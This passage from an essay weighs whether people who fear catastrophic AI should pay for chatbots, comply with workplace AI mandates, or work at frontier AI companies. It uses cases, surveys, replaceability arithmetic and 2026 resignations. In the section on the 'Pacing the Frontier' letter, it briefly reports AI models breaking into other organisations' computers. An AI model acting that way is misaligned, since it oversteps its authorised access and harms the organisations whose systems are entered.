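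She could estimate how much credibility she can lose before using Claude hurts her campaign. Suppose Claude lets her do 40 hours of work in 35, so she gets about 14% more done per hour. If her influence is proportional to her work multiplied by her persuasiveness, she breaks even when her average persuasiveness falls by 12.5%. If a quarter of her audience finds out about the subscription, those people would have to become half as easy to persuade to cancel out the gain. That seems unlikely for people who use chatbots themselves. Her average persuasiveness is more likely to fall by 12.5% if a hostile interviewer brings up the subscription on television and her whole audience finds out at once.

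Perfect consistency can also put people off. Attari and her colleagues first advised climate advocates to save energy in their own lives, but later called that advice incomplete. An advocate who goes very far may seem to be reproaching everyone else. Psychologists call the resulting hostility do-gooder derogation, and Gregg Sparkman and Attari studied it alongside inconsistency in a 2020 paper on climate advocates. In a 2012 study by Julia Minson and Benoît Monin, 47% of meat eaters gave negative words when asked what they associated with vegetarians. Participants also rated vegetarians less favourably after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. If the campaigner gives up chatbots and tells every audience about it, she may annoy some of the people whose support she needs.

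### Refusing to eat there

The arguments above concern whether abstention works. Some people avoid chatbots for a different kind of reason, which the person who proposed the murderer's restaurant comparison on LessWrong was trying to express. He accepted that his own use would make a negligible difference. He still felt disdain for chatbots because they seemed to him like the beginning of the end, and he wanted to know whether he should feel that way.

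Besides the owner's motive, the restaurant differs from an AI company in that the family in the story is already dead, while the catastrophe is only a possibility. A closer comparison would be an owner who stores gas cylinders unsafely in a cellar next to a school. A parent petitioning the council to close the place would look strange eating lunch there every day, even if her lunches made an explosion no more likely. Other parents might wonder whether she believed her own petition. She could truthfully say that the food is good and the danger is to the school, but many of them would still feel that she should eat somewhere else. It wouldn't reassure them much that the owner was reckless rather than malicious.

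In "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979), Thomas Hill argues that someone can have good reason to dissociate herself from a serious injustice even when her protest won't end it. We think better of a person who refuses to shake a torturer's hand, whether or not her refusal prevents any torture. On this view, the campaigner's refusal would express whose side she is on, and its effect on Anthropic's revenue would be irrelevant.

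The campaigner already expresses her opposition to AI development in speeches every weekend, so she has a weaker expressive reason to avoid chatbots than someone who has no other way to object. However, making speeches requires little sacrifice, and giving up something useful shows that she means what she says. Her expressive reason seems real but weak, and a modest benefit to the campaign could outweigh it.

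In the comments on *10 non-boring ways I've used AI in the last month*, a LessWrong user who expects AI to end humanity describes an argument with his wife. She asked whether he wasn't ashamed to spend so much time with AI, and said he was encouraging it with his attention, if not his money. He replied that he might be wrong about the danger, and that you have to understand an enemy to fight it. He admitted that he still felt guilty and wondered whether he was a collaborator. Another commenter objected to the first reply, saying that nobody justifies smoking on the grounds that it doesn't guarantee cancer. The second reply is better, but it justifies only the hours he spends learning something.

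Alexei, who answered the restaurant question on LessWrong, has given up ChatGPT and all similar tools. He compares this to being vegan. It has become a moral choice about how to live, and he doesn't want to be militant about it or think less of friends who use chatbots. He also says that refusing to buy is all the leverage he has as a consumer, which is true, but he can also write to a politician. If Petillo is right about the ten letters, one letter may count for more than many years of not subscribing.

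Veganism is a useful comparison because vegans also set an example. People who have eaten with a contented vegan know that veganism is possible and roughly what it involves. Alexei's mildness probably makes his example more effective, since people are less likely to feel judged by him. The campaigner could set a smaller example without giving up Claude for good. Labourdette suggests working without AI from time to time to see what has changed. If the campaigner did that for a month and told the other volunteers how many extra hours it took, they would have a better idea of what they would give up by abstaining.

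## The professional whose employer requires AI

The campaigner can give up Claude for a month and see what happens. A programmer with the same worry might lose a promotion if she tried that, because her employer pays for AI tools and checks whether she uses them. A lecturer whose university has bought a chatbot licence for everyone is usually freer to refuse, though his colleagues and students may expect him to use it. Neither the programmer nor the lecturer chose these tools or pays for them.

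### What employers demand

In mid-2025 the head of the Microsoft division behind GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, told staff that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider it when judging performance, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad, wait until AI mandates start*. Accenture told senior staff that it would look for "regular adoption" when deciding promotions. Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It* reports that Google has begun to count AI use in some engineers' reviews. Conductor, a marketing firm of 300 people, gives each employee an AI score from one to five. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

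IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI, though "some" could mean very few. A survey by the consulting firm Section better shows what an individual worker faces. In October 2025, 42% of tech workers told Section that their direct manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier. Section sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

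### A company that asked for twice as much

He and colleagues studied one mandate. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers and told them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and, if they accept it, merge. The company set no limit on what anyone could spend on the tools.

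The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes. After adjusting for these, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, because developers chose when to start using AI.

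Results like these put professionals who refuse at a disadvantage even if nobody punishes them. A programmer who went on producing 21 pull requests a month would have gone from average to less than half the average in about a year. In the study, 113 of the 564 developers never used the tools, but some of them may have left before the mandate rather than refused.

She couldn't have avoided AI completely either. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, and each reviewer handled twice as many as before. Even if she wrote every line by hand, she would spend much of her week checking code Claude had written for other people.

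The company's average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about as much as 43 people pay for subscriptions like the analyst's. A programmer who agonises over a $20 subscription at home but uses her work account freely is worrying about the much smaller payment.

### How far pressure excuses

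An employee threatened with a poor performance review is more like Aristotle's captain, who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, than like Lepora and Goodin's bank teller, who is excused for acting at gunpoint. The captain could have kept the cargo, so in a sense he acts willingly, but no sensible person would have kept it, and we don't blame him. An employee who would lose her livelihood by refusing to use AI is in a similar position, but one who would lose only a bonus is not.

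Suppose a company requires two programmers to use Claude, and they use it equally. One has a visa that depends on the job and supports her parents, and the other has two years' savings and hears from recruiters every week. It would be unreasonable to ask the first to risk her job to keep $10,000 a year from a company as rich as Anthropic. The second has less of an excuse. She has a better one if every employer in her field has the same requirement, because she would then have to leave the profession, not just the company, to avoid it.

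Pressure from her employer excuses only the AI use it compels. If $200 worth of use a month would satisfy her manager and she spends $856 because she likes the tool, she can't blame the mandate for the other $656. She also loses much of her excuse if the company offers an exemption and she never asks for it.

The chief technology officer bears much more responsibility. If 400 developers each spend $856 a month, his policy sends about $4.1 million a year to Anthropic. Investors and competitors may have pressed him to do something about AI, but he chose the target and let people spend without limit.

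His large share of the blame doesn't necessarily reduce hers, because two people can both be fully responsible for the same thing. She is less to blame because she would lose a lot by refusing, and this would be true even if nobody were at fault for the pressure, as nobody is at fault for the captain's storm. The officer may have an excuse she lacks, if he has never come across the case against capability development and had no reason to. She can remove that excuse by explaining her objection to him.

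The lecturer can easily become a policy-maker himself. If he sets 200 students an assignment that they can complete only with a chatbot, he is pressuring them to use AI, and some of them may share his worry about it.

### Two arguments against a university's use of AI

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (Journal of Applied Philosophy, 2025), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht asks whether a university should ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He considers only the university's conduct, not whether the students act wrongly. The harms he discusses are AI's use of energy, water and minerals, the treatment of workers who screen disturbing material for as little as $1.50 an hour, and students' loss of privacy. He doesn't discuss the danger of more capable AI, but he thinks the same reasoning extends to other objections.

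The first argument is that a university that allows AI makes these harms worse. De Fine Licht replies that companies train general models for the whole world, so one university's ban wouldn't lead them to train fewer. He compares the electricity used to train GPT-4 with the annual use of 2,000 American households, in a country with about 145 million homes, and expects models to become more efficient. Even if expected harm is what matters, he thinks one university's contribution is effectively zero. A ban also wouldn't change how the companies treat their workers.

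He considers two ways a university might matter more. A lenient policy at Harvard could encourage other universities to follow, but one at a less famous university probably wouldn't. A ban might save some of the water used in answering students' questions, but only if students obeyed it. Many would probably use the tools secretly, without the privacy protections of a licence the university had checked.

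According to the second argument, taking part in a harmful practice is wrong whether or not it makes a difference. De Fine Licht connects this with Kutz's Complicity Principle and with the Kantian question of what would happen if every university excused itself in the same way. He gives several replies:

- The harms come from how particular companies behave, and those companies could pay workers properly and use cleaner energy. Tools built on open models are also further removed from the original wrongs.
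- A university should respond in a way that suits its purpose, which is education. It can teach careful use and press for better conditions, and it then acts on a different principle from a university that takes the benefits and ignores the harms.
- Even a strong reason to restrict AI may conflict with an equally strong reason not to, since a ban could hurt students, especially those with the least money and time.
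- Computers and servers contain materials from mines that damage the environment and exploit workers. If the university had to restrict everything produced in this way, it could hardly function.

He concludes that universities should guide students' use of AI and buy carefully chosen licences. He also thinks they should act together to demand better practices, because AI companies want them as customers and want to hire their graduates.

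### Do his replies work for capability development?

His answer to the first argument is weaker when the harm is capability development. He largely discounts the energy used in training because universities use models that companies have already trained. But a licence fee helps to pay for the next model, which is the one the lecturer fears. A university that paid $3 a month for each of 40,000 people would spend $1.44 million a year, as much as 6,000 subscribers like the analyst. At the earlier estimate of 10 cents to offset the harm from each dollar, offsetting the licence would cost $144,000 a year, more than most lecturers earn. That harm is a tiny part of the industry's effect, but it seems wrong to treat it as zero.

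Two of his other points weaken his case here. More efficient training uses less electricity per model, but it also lets a company train a stronger model on the same budget. A licence with good privacy terms protects students but earns the company more money.

His first reply to the second argument also mostly fails. A frontier AI company could pay its content moderators better, but it would no longer be a frontier AI company if it stopped developing more capable models. The point about distance still helps a university that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since the university pays the developer nothing.

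The comparison with computers shows that it is unreasonable to demand that anyone stop paying every company connected with capability development. Google trains frontier models and Microsoft sells computing power to Anthropic, so a university that refused to pay any such company might have to switch email providers.

But the comparison doesn't defeat the second argument as de Fine Licht states it. He says the university has a pro tanto reason to restrict AI, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. A university can sensibly have a reason of that kind to restrict computers too, but its need for them outweighs it. A chatbot licence is easier to give up, since universities taught without one in 2021. The lecturer can therefore consistently object to the licence and keep his laptop. His case will weaken if graduates come to need experience with these tools to find work.

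De Fine Licht is writing about universities, and the lecturer's own use has a smaller effect than a university's. If his university pays a flat fee, abstaining doesn't reduce what the AI company receives this year, although low usage may count against renewing the licence. The programmer's employer pays for what she uses, so its bill falls as soon as she uses less.

### People who refuse

Most of the evidence about refusal comes from people who could say no without losing their jobs. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs, nearly all of them at American universities. Of those who had never used AI for programming or had stopped, 210 explained why. Forty-five gave an ethical reason, and the same number wanted to develop or keep their own skills. Slightly fewer didn't need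 the tools, found that they saved no time, or distrusted their accuracy.

The ethical reasons included 25 mentions of the environment and 24 of AI companies and their practices. No category was about AI becoming more capable, though some respondents may have had this in mind. One respondent accused the companies of "highly immoral practices despite recognizing the negative impacts of their work." The sample was not random, so it can't show how common these views are. But it suggests that the programmer could find colleagues who would support her request for a different policy, even if few of them share her reason.

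For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024. Eight never used generative AI and six rarely did. One had avoided it because developers trained their models on artists' work without consent. Another had once asked a model to explain a technical concept and felt guilty, calling it "almost a type of betrayal to my values".

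Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so refusing put little income at risk for most of them, but it had other drawbacks. One now shares work only in person to keep it out of training data. Another had friends who filmed themselves drawing so that nobody could accuse them of using AI.

Taylor and colleagues also describe a science-fiction writer who would never use AI to write her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. Her rule protects the part of her work she cares about most, but it is a poor rule for someone who objects to capability development, because an AI company earns as much from a page of a pitch letter as from a page of fiction.

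### Conscientious objection at work

A few employees have won formal exemptions from using AI at work. In June 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, got permission to write her code by hand, according to National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs*. In late September the University of Kentucky exempted David Durman, a research administrator and humanist. Higher Ed Dive's *U of Kentucky grants employee religious exemption from AI use* reports that he objected to AI's environmental costs, its effect on people's livelihoods and its "theft of human creativity". The university decided he could do the essential parts of his job without AI, but it may review the exemption if the job changes. He must still work with colleagues who use AI and submit material to AI tools when necessary,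 according to Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work*.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court decided *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer claiming undue hardship has had to show that the accommodation would substantially increase its costs. According to the National Law Review article, disputes over AI have not yet reached the courts. A company like the one He and colleagues studied might argue that an engineer who doesn't use AI produces far less, but it is unclear whether a judge would accept that as undue hardship.

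It is also unclear whether the programmer's objection would qualify. She wouldn't have to believe in God, since federal courts have treated humanism as a religion. Mondaq's *Employers Should Prepare For Religious Objections To Workplace AI Use* mentions "moral complicity" as a possible basis for an employee's religious objection. But Title VII doesn't generally protect political opinions. If she says that there is a 10% chance of disaster and that governments should act, her objection will sound like a forecast and a policy opinion. It is more likely to qualify if she believes that her conscience forbids her to help anyone gamble with other people's lives. Mondaq's *When Faith Meets The Algorithm* describes a similar distinction in Ontario, where human rights law protects creed but probably not general resistance to AI.

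Two employees could give the same moral argument, and only the one whose argument was part of a religion or a comparable system of belief would have a legal claim. Employers can avoid this unequal treatment by offering the same terms to anyone with a serious moral objection. Unions can also negotiate protection that doesn't depend on belief. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios barred companies from requiring writers to use AI software for their writing.

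### What an employee can do without resigning

National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) lists requests an employee might make, including exemption from AI tasks, permission to use manual methods, and performance measures that don't penalise abstention. Changing the measures may do the most good, because a target for AI use sends money to AI companies whether or not the use is productive. A security executive told IT Brew that employees may misuse AI just to satisfy their reviewers, and suggested that managers specify what they want people to achieve with it. The programmer could make the same suggestion without mentioning catastrophe.

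If her employer refuses, she can still use AI only for tasks that require it and choose cheaper models where they are good enough. Cutting her use from $856 to $200 a month would keep about $7,900 a year from Anthropic, as much as 33 subscribers pay. She would probably fall somewhat behind heavier users, since the gains that He and colleagues found grew with use. She should also tell her team, because they may have to take on some of her work. The worst response would be to send the model pointless requests to meet a usage target, which would deceive her employer and still pay Anthropic.

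The lecturer can tell his students that the university's licence does not mean he endorses AI, and offer them a way to complete each assignment without a chatbot. Like the campaigner, he should say when he has used AI to help with something he publishes.

Both of them can probably achieve most by influencing what their employers buy. If the programmer persuaded her company to move half of the $4.1 million it spends on AI to open-weight models from an independent host, she would divert about as much money as 8,600 subscribers pay. With a 1% chance of success, she would divert the equivalent of 86 subscriptions on average, twice what she could by giving up AI altogether. She could also ask the company to favour suppliers that let outsiders inspect new models before release.

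A single university may be too small a customer to win a condition like that, but a group of universities might, as de Fine Licht suggests. The lecturer should contact colleagues at other universities well before the licence is due for renewal, while the supplier could still lose the sale.

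## A job at a frontier AI company

The programmer and the lecturer only use AI tools. Someone who helps build them while fearing where they lead is more like George, a chemist whom Bernard Williams invented in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George is in poor health and out of work, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

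A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will say that George should obviously take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong because it ignores George's integrity. For Williams, a person has integrity when he acts from the commitments he has built his life around, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of them. If George has to drop it whenever a keener chemist would otherwise take the job, other people's plans will determine what he does with his life. Williams also denies that George is as responsible for another man's research as for his own.

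The usual reply is that the people these weapons kill won't care whether George helped make them. A consequentialist can add that if George wants there to be fewer such weapons, his own commitment implies that he should take the job and work slowly. Williams could say that George is committed to having no part in making them, which is different from wanting as few as possible. Many people would respect that commitment, but it becomes harder to put first as more lives depend on the choice. Working slowly is also a problem, because George would be taking a salary for work he meant to do badly.

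Both sides accept the older chemist's prediction about what will happen if George refuses. Williams can make it true because George's case is a thought experiment, but an engineer with a real job offer has to find out what would happen if they refused.

### Will someone else do it?

Suppose a frontier AI company offers a job to an engineer who fears capability development. If one unit is the work an average engineer does in a year, the yearly effect of her accepting is:

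capability work added = (her work − next candidate's work) + extra work elsewhere − work her influence prevents

She would do 1.2 units of work and the next candidate 1.0. If he gave up on AI after losing the job to her, she would add only 0.2. But he will probably apply to another AI company, where he may displace someone who then applies to a third. If the industry ends up with 0.6 more engineers than it would have had without her, she adds 0.8 units, or two thirds of her work, before counting her influence.

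That 0.6 depends on how hiring responds to pay. One more willing engineer makes engineers slightly cheaper, so companies hire a few more while some engineers leave for other work. In a simple model of the labour market:

extra engineers per recruit = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing engineers falls. If the demand elasticity is 1.5 and the supply elasticity is 1, the result is 0.6. If the companies have a fixed number of posts, the result is zero.

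80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their work, doubts that the number of posts is fixed. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), it argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, and that a job offer is itself some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate.

The table applies the formula to both cases, leaving out influence.

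| Case | Own work | Next candidate's work | Extra work elsewhere | Capability or weapons work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George, only one laboratory | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| George, a second laboratory short of staff | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Engineer, fixed number of posts | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Engineer, companies short of staff | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the keen chemist has an 80% chance of finding work at another weapons laboratory. George then increases weapons research by taking the job, even though he is only half as productive as the keen chemist. The older chemist's argument works only if George's taking the job keeps the keen chemist out of weapons research.

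The engineer's influence could change the result. If she has a 1% chance each year of persuading the company to move a ten-person team from capability work to safety for a year, she prevents an average of 0.1 units a year. To cancel the 0.8 she adds, she would need an 8% chance every year. That seems far too high for a new recruit, though perhaps not for a senior one.

The argument that "someone else will do it" also fails when many people act on it. Anthropic could replace one engineer, but if 500 of its roughly 5,300 employees refused a project in the same week, it could not quickly find 500 equally good replacements.

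An engineer who excuses her capability work by saying that someone else would have done it can't take full credit for safety research that someone else would also have done. Her argument also doesn't excuse her for taking part, any more than the bomber crewman's argument excused him. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway.

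### Capability, safety and support jobs

80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data is the kind of capability work that speeds up AI development most. It thinks that adapting finished models and building products contributes less, although good products attract investment. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring forward AI powerful enough to transform society.

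It allows for exceptions. Slowing down now might lead to faster progress later, because the world's supply of chips would keep growing in the meantime. An unusually responsible company might prevent harm by staying ahead of careless ones. Either argument could justify taking a job that advances AI capabilities, but each depends on a prediction about the industry that an applicant can hardly check.

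An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends taking a capability job early in a career. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the effort and may learn enough to do much more for safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The harm from 1/6,000 of the effort could also be large. One LessWrong participant used a crude estimate of a billion expected deaths, and 1/6,000 of that is about 167,000. Even if that overstates the engineer's effect a hundredfold, she would have to do a great deal of good later to make up for it.

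People in support jobs can easily underestimate their effect. A recruiter may be much easier to replace than an engineer, but if she fills 20 engineering posts a year and her replacement would have filled 19, she adds one engineer to the company. Some of her recruits may come from rival AI companies, which would make the gain to the industry smaller. 80,000 Hours advises against jobs in sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations for anyone who doesn't strongly trust the company's leaders. It treats information security differently, because preventing the theft of powerful models is probably good even at an irresponsible company.

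The same reasoning applies to the benefits of a safety job. Suppose a researcher would do 1.2 units of safety work in the job and the next candidate would do 0.8, half of which would continue elsewhere if the researcher were hired instead. Accepting then adds 0.8 units of safety research (1.2 − 0.8 + 0.4). If she could add 0.7 at a government institute, the company job's advantage is only 0.1, and the company's gain from employing her could outweigh that.

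Safety work inside a company can also help the company sell more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control. It also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance.

### Influence from within

80,000 Hours concludes that a job at a frontier AI company may be the best option for some people and extremely harmful for others. Safety staff can get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside. It warns that high pay can make it hard to quit and that colleagues can gradually change what a person believes, so anyone who joins should keep friends outside the company and enough savings to leave. It also discloses that the co-founder of its largest funder is married to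 Anthropic's president, which is a possible conflict of interest but doesn't make the advice wrong.

80,000 Hours considers influence over the company's direction a bonus, and seldom a good main reason to join. Its best example of such influence is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tied the company's safety precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. People inside Anthropic must have written that policy, but most employees never get the chance to do such work.

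Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful about staff who complain. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies fear losing talented people who decide they are working for the wrong side. He describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had quietly circulated, under which the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced one court that catastrophe was imminent. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite some of the clauses that limited state laws, but the changes apparently wouldn't let states halt training. Wiblin urges Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. The criticism he describes came largely from the public, so the episode doesn't show how much employees can achieve.

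Employees can also lose their jobs. According to Wiblin, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. It later referred to a more serious breach of trust but didn't describe it. The firings may have been justified, but colleagues who don't know the reason may still become more cautious about objecting.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes another obstacle. He joined Anthropic in 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. He thinks the company's leaders sincerely care about the world. But he argues that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that does so becomes easier to defend. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then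 planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

This is one former employee's account, but people with good motives could easily reason this way. An employee whose views change along with her employer's won't notice the change. Before starting, she could write down what would make her resign and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

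Critics go further and argue that having safety staff strengthens the company by making it look respectable to recruits, regulators and customers. An EA Forum commenter argues that advice to join the companies also drew away people who might have become independent critics in universities. Wiblin's point about talent gives the critics some support, because if engineers need to believe that their company is responsible, its safety team helps recruit them.

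This objection applies much more to a famous researcher than to a junior one, though a famous researcher can also withdraw some of that respectability by speaking frankly. One LessWrong participant wanted to stigmatise everyone in the industry but welcome back those who denounced their employers. Another, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that comparisons with Nazi officials did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Critics who need insiders to speak out therefore have a practical reason to condemn the work rather than the people doing it.

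### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed it, and Fortune (2026) also lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Fortune describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but the statement did not yet ask anyone to do so.

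akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Perhaps some feared trouble at work and others just wanted to avoid attention from the press. Fear of their employers would be a little surprising, since Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement by the following day.

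The letter made the worry harder to dismiss as something only outsiders feel. By September more than 1,300 employees had signed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. But the companies were also investigating how their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which would have been reason enough to pause. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

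A signatory who went back to training models the next day contributed as much to AI development as before. Like the fishing-boat owner who campaigns for a closed season, she can say she wants a rule that applies to everyone. That defence is weaker for a chief executive, who can slow his own company and has more influence than anyone over whether rivals follow.

The employees also had more power than they used. Cutting OpenAI's revenue by a tenth would require 12.5 million subscribers to cancel, but a tenth of the signatories, about 113 people, might have caused serious delays by refusing to work on automating AI research until their companies accepted outside inspection. Serious delays would have been especially likely if the group included the few people who understood a particular system. They would have risked their jobs, though a conditional pledge could have reduced that risk.

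### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

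His thread also rejected the replaceability argument. In the Turkish version, published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Coxon had tried to stay at Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered a safety role, but "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but he objected to where the industry was heading, which he could judge partly from public information.

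Anthropic lost little labour when Coxon resigned. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and the company could presumably replace him. But *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026). In October, Coxon testified to New York's city council.

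*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged after the post and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown within the week. Coxon may have influenced those calls, but the summer's break-ins and the July letter came first, and nobody can separate their effects from his. Investment also continued, and Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record ten weeks after he resigned.

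People who stayed at Anthropic made Coxon's warning more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls staying despite these fears a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved thinks that stopping alone would let someone less worried take the lead.

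Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about much of the danger, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Williams's account of integrity allows for both choices. Hubinger can see his job as carrying out his commitment to making AI safe, while Coxon felt that even a safety job would betray his own. Whether Hubinger does more good by staying is a separate question that depends on what his team produces and whether the company acts on it.

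Others have left with less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter about a world "in peril" and constant pressure to set values aside. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* complains that the letter contained almost no specifics and notes that such resignations are often self-exonerating advertisements. Readers could tell that Sharma was troubled, but not what Anthropic should change.

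David Robinson was much more specific when he left OpenAI's safety team in the autumn. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, where he argued that the company learns by trial and error, and that this becomes unacceptable as the harm from an error grows. He wanted AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup at nuclear power plants. There is no obvious sign that OpenAI did so, but a regulator could turn his essay into rules, unlike Sharma's letter.

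Leaving can also weaken the safety work that remains. In 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Most resignations attract little attention, so someone who resigns hoping to repeat Coxon's effect may not succeed. A safety researcher doing useful work might do better to stay until she has something specific to say. An engineer on a training run has less reason to wait, because each month she stays adds to the danger.

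### Employees compared with customers

By the earlier estimate, the analyst's subscription provides one part in 280 million of Anthropic's revenue. The average employee provides one part in 5,300 of its labour, a share about 53,000 times as large. Labour and money are not directly comparable, and Anthropic also depends heavily on chips, but no obvious adjustment would make the two contributions similar.

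The engineer also takes part in a way the analyst doesn't. Even if she dreads the next model, she does her share by helping to train it, like Kutz's reluctant navigator. A safety researcher is harder to classify. One who tests whether models deceive people may share only the company's aim of making them safe, but if he also wants Anthropic to win the race so that nobody worse does, he shares more of its purpose, though he may not admit it.

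Unlike customers, employees earn a salary from the company and usually receive shares. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested. Most of his former colleagues were multimillionaires after Anthropic's first day on the stock exchange, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Such pay doesn't increase what an engineer contributes, but it gives her a much stronger reason than the analyst has to want the company to succeed, because she might lose a fortune if it cancelled its next model.

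High pay also weakens the excuse of need. George had a family to feed and no other offer. An engineer who has earned enough to retire can't claim that kind of need, although a new recruit whose visa depends on the job might.

Employees usually know more as well. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing its models, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. If he is right, the people with the most power to change the company are also the least able to plead ignorance. Employees may also know things the public doesn't, and can do some good by lawfully revealing them.

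Coxon's public advice is consistent with these differences. He left the industry but advises ordinary users to keep using chatbots, which he considers useful, and to remember that far more capable systems will follow.

### Owning shares

Shareholders contribute capital, but usually less than they may think. People who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO gave the company new money, but anyone who buys them on the stock exchange pays the previous owner and affects the company only by raising the share price slightly. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so $10,000 of shares is about one part in 130 million of the company. Other investors would readily buy those shares, so replaceability is a much better defence for a shareholder than for an engineer.

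A shareholder profits when the company does well, so she has some reason to share its purpose. That may be why LessWrong voters rejected investing but accepted safety jobs. Still, a safety employee probably helps a company more than a small shareholder does, though the employee at least does safety work in return.

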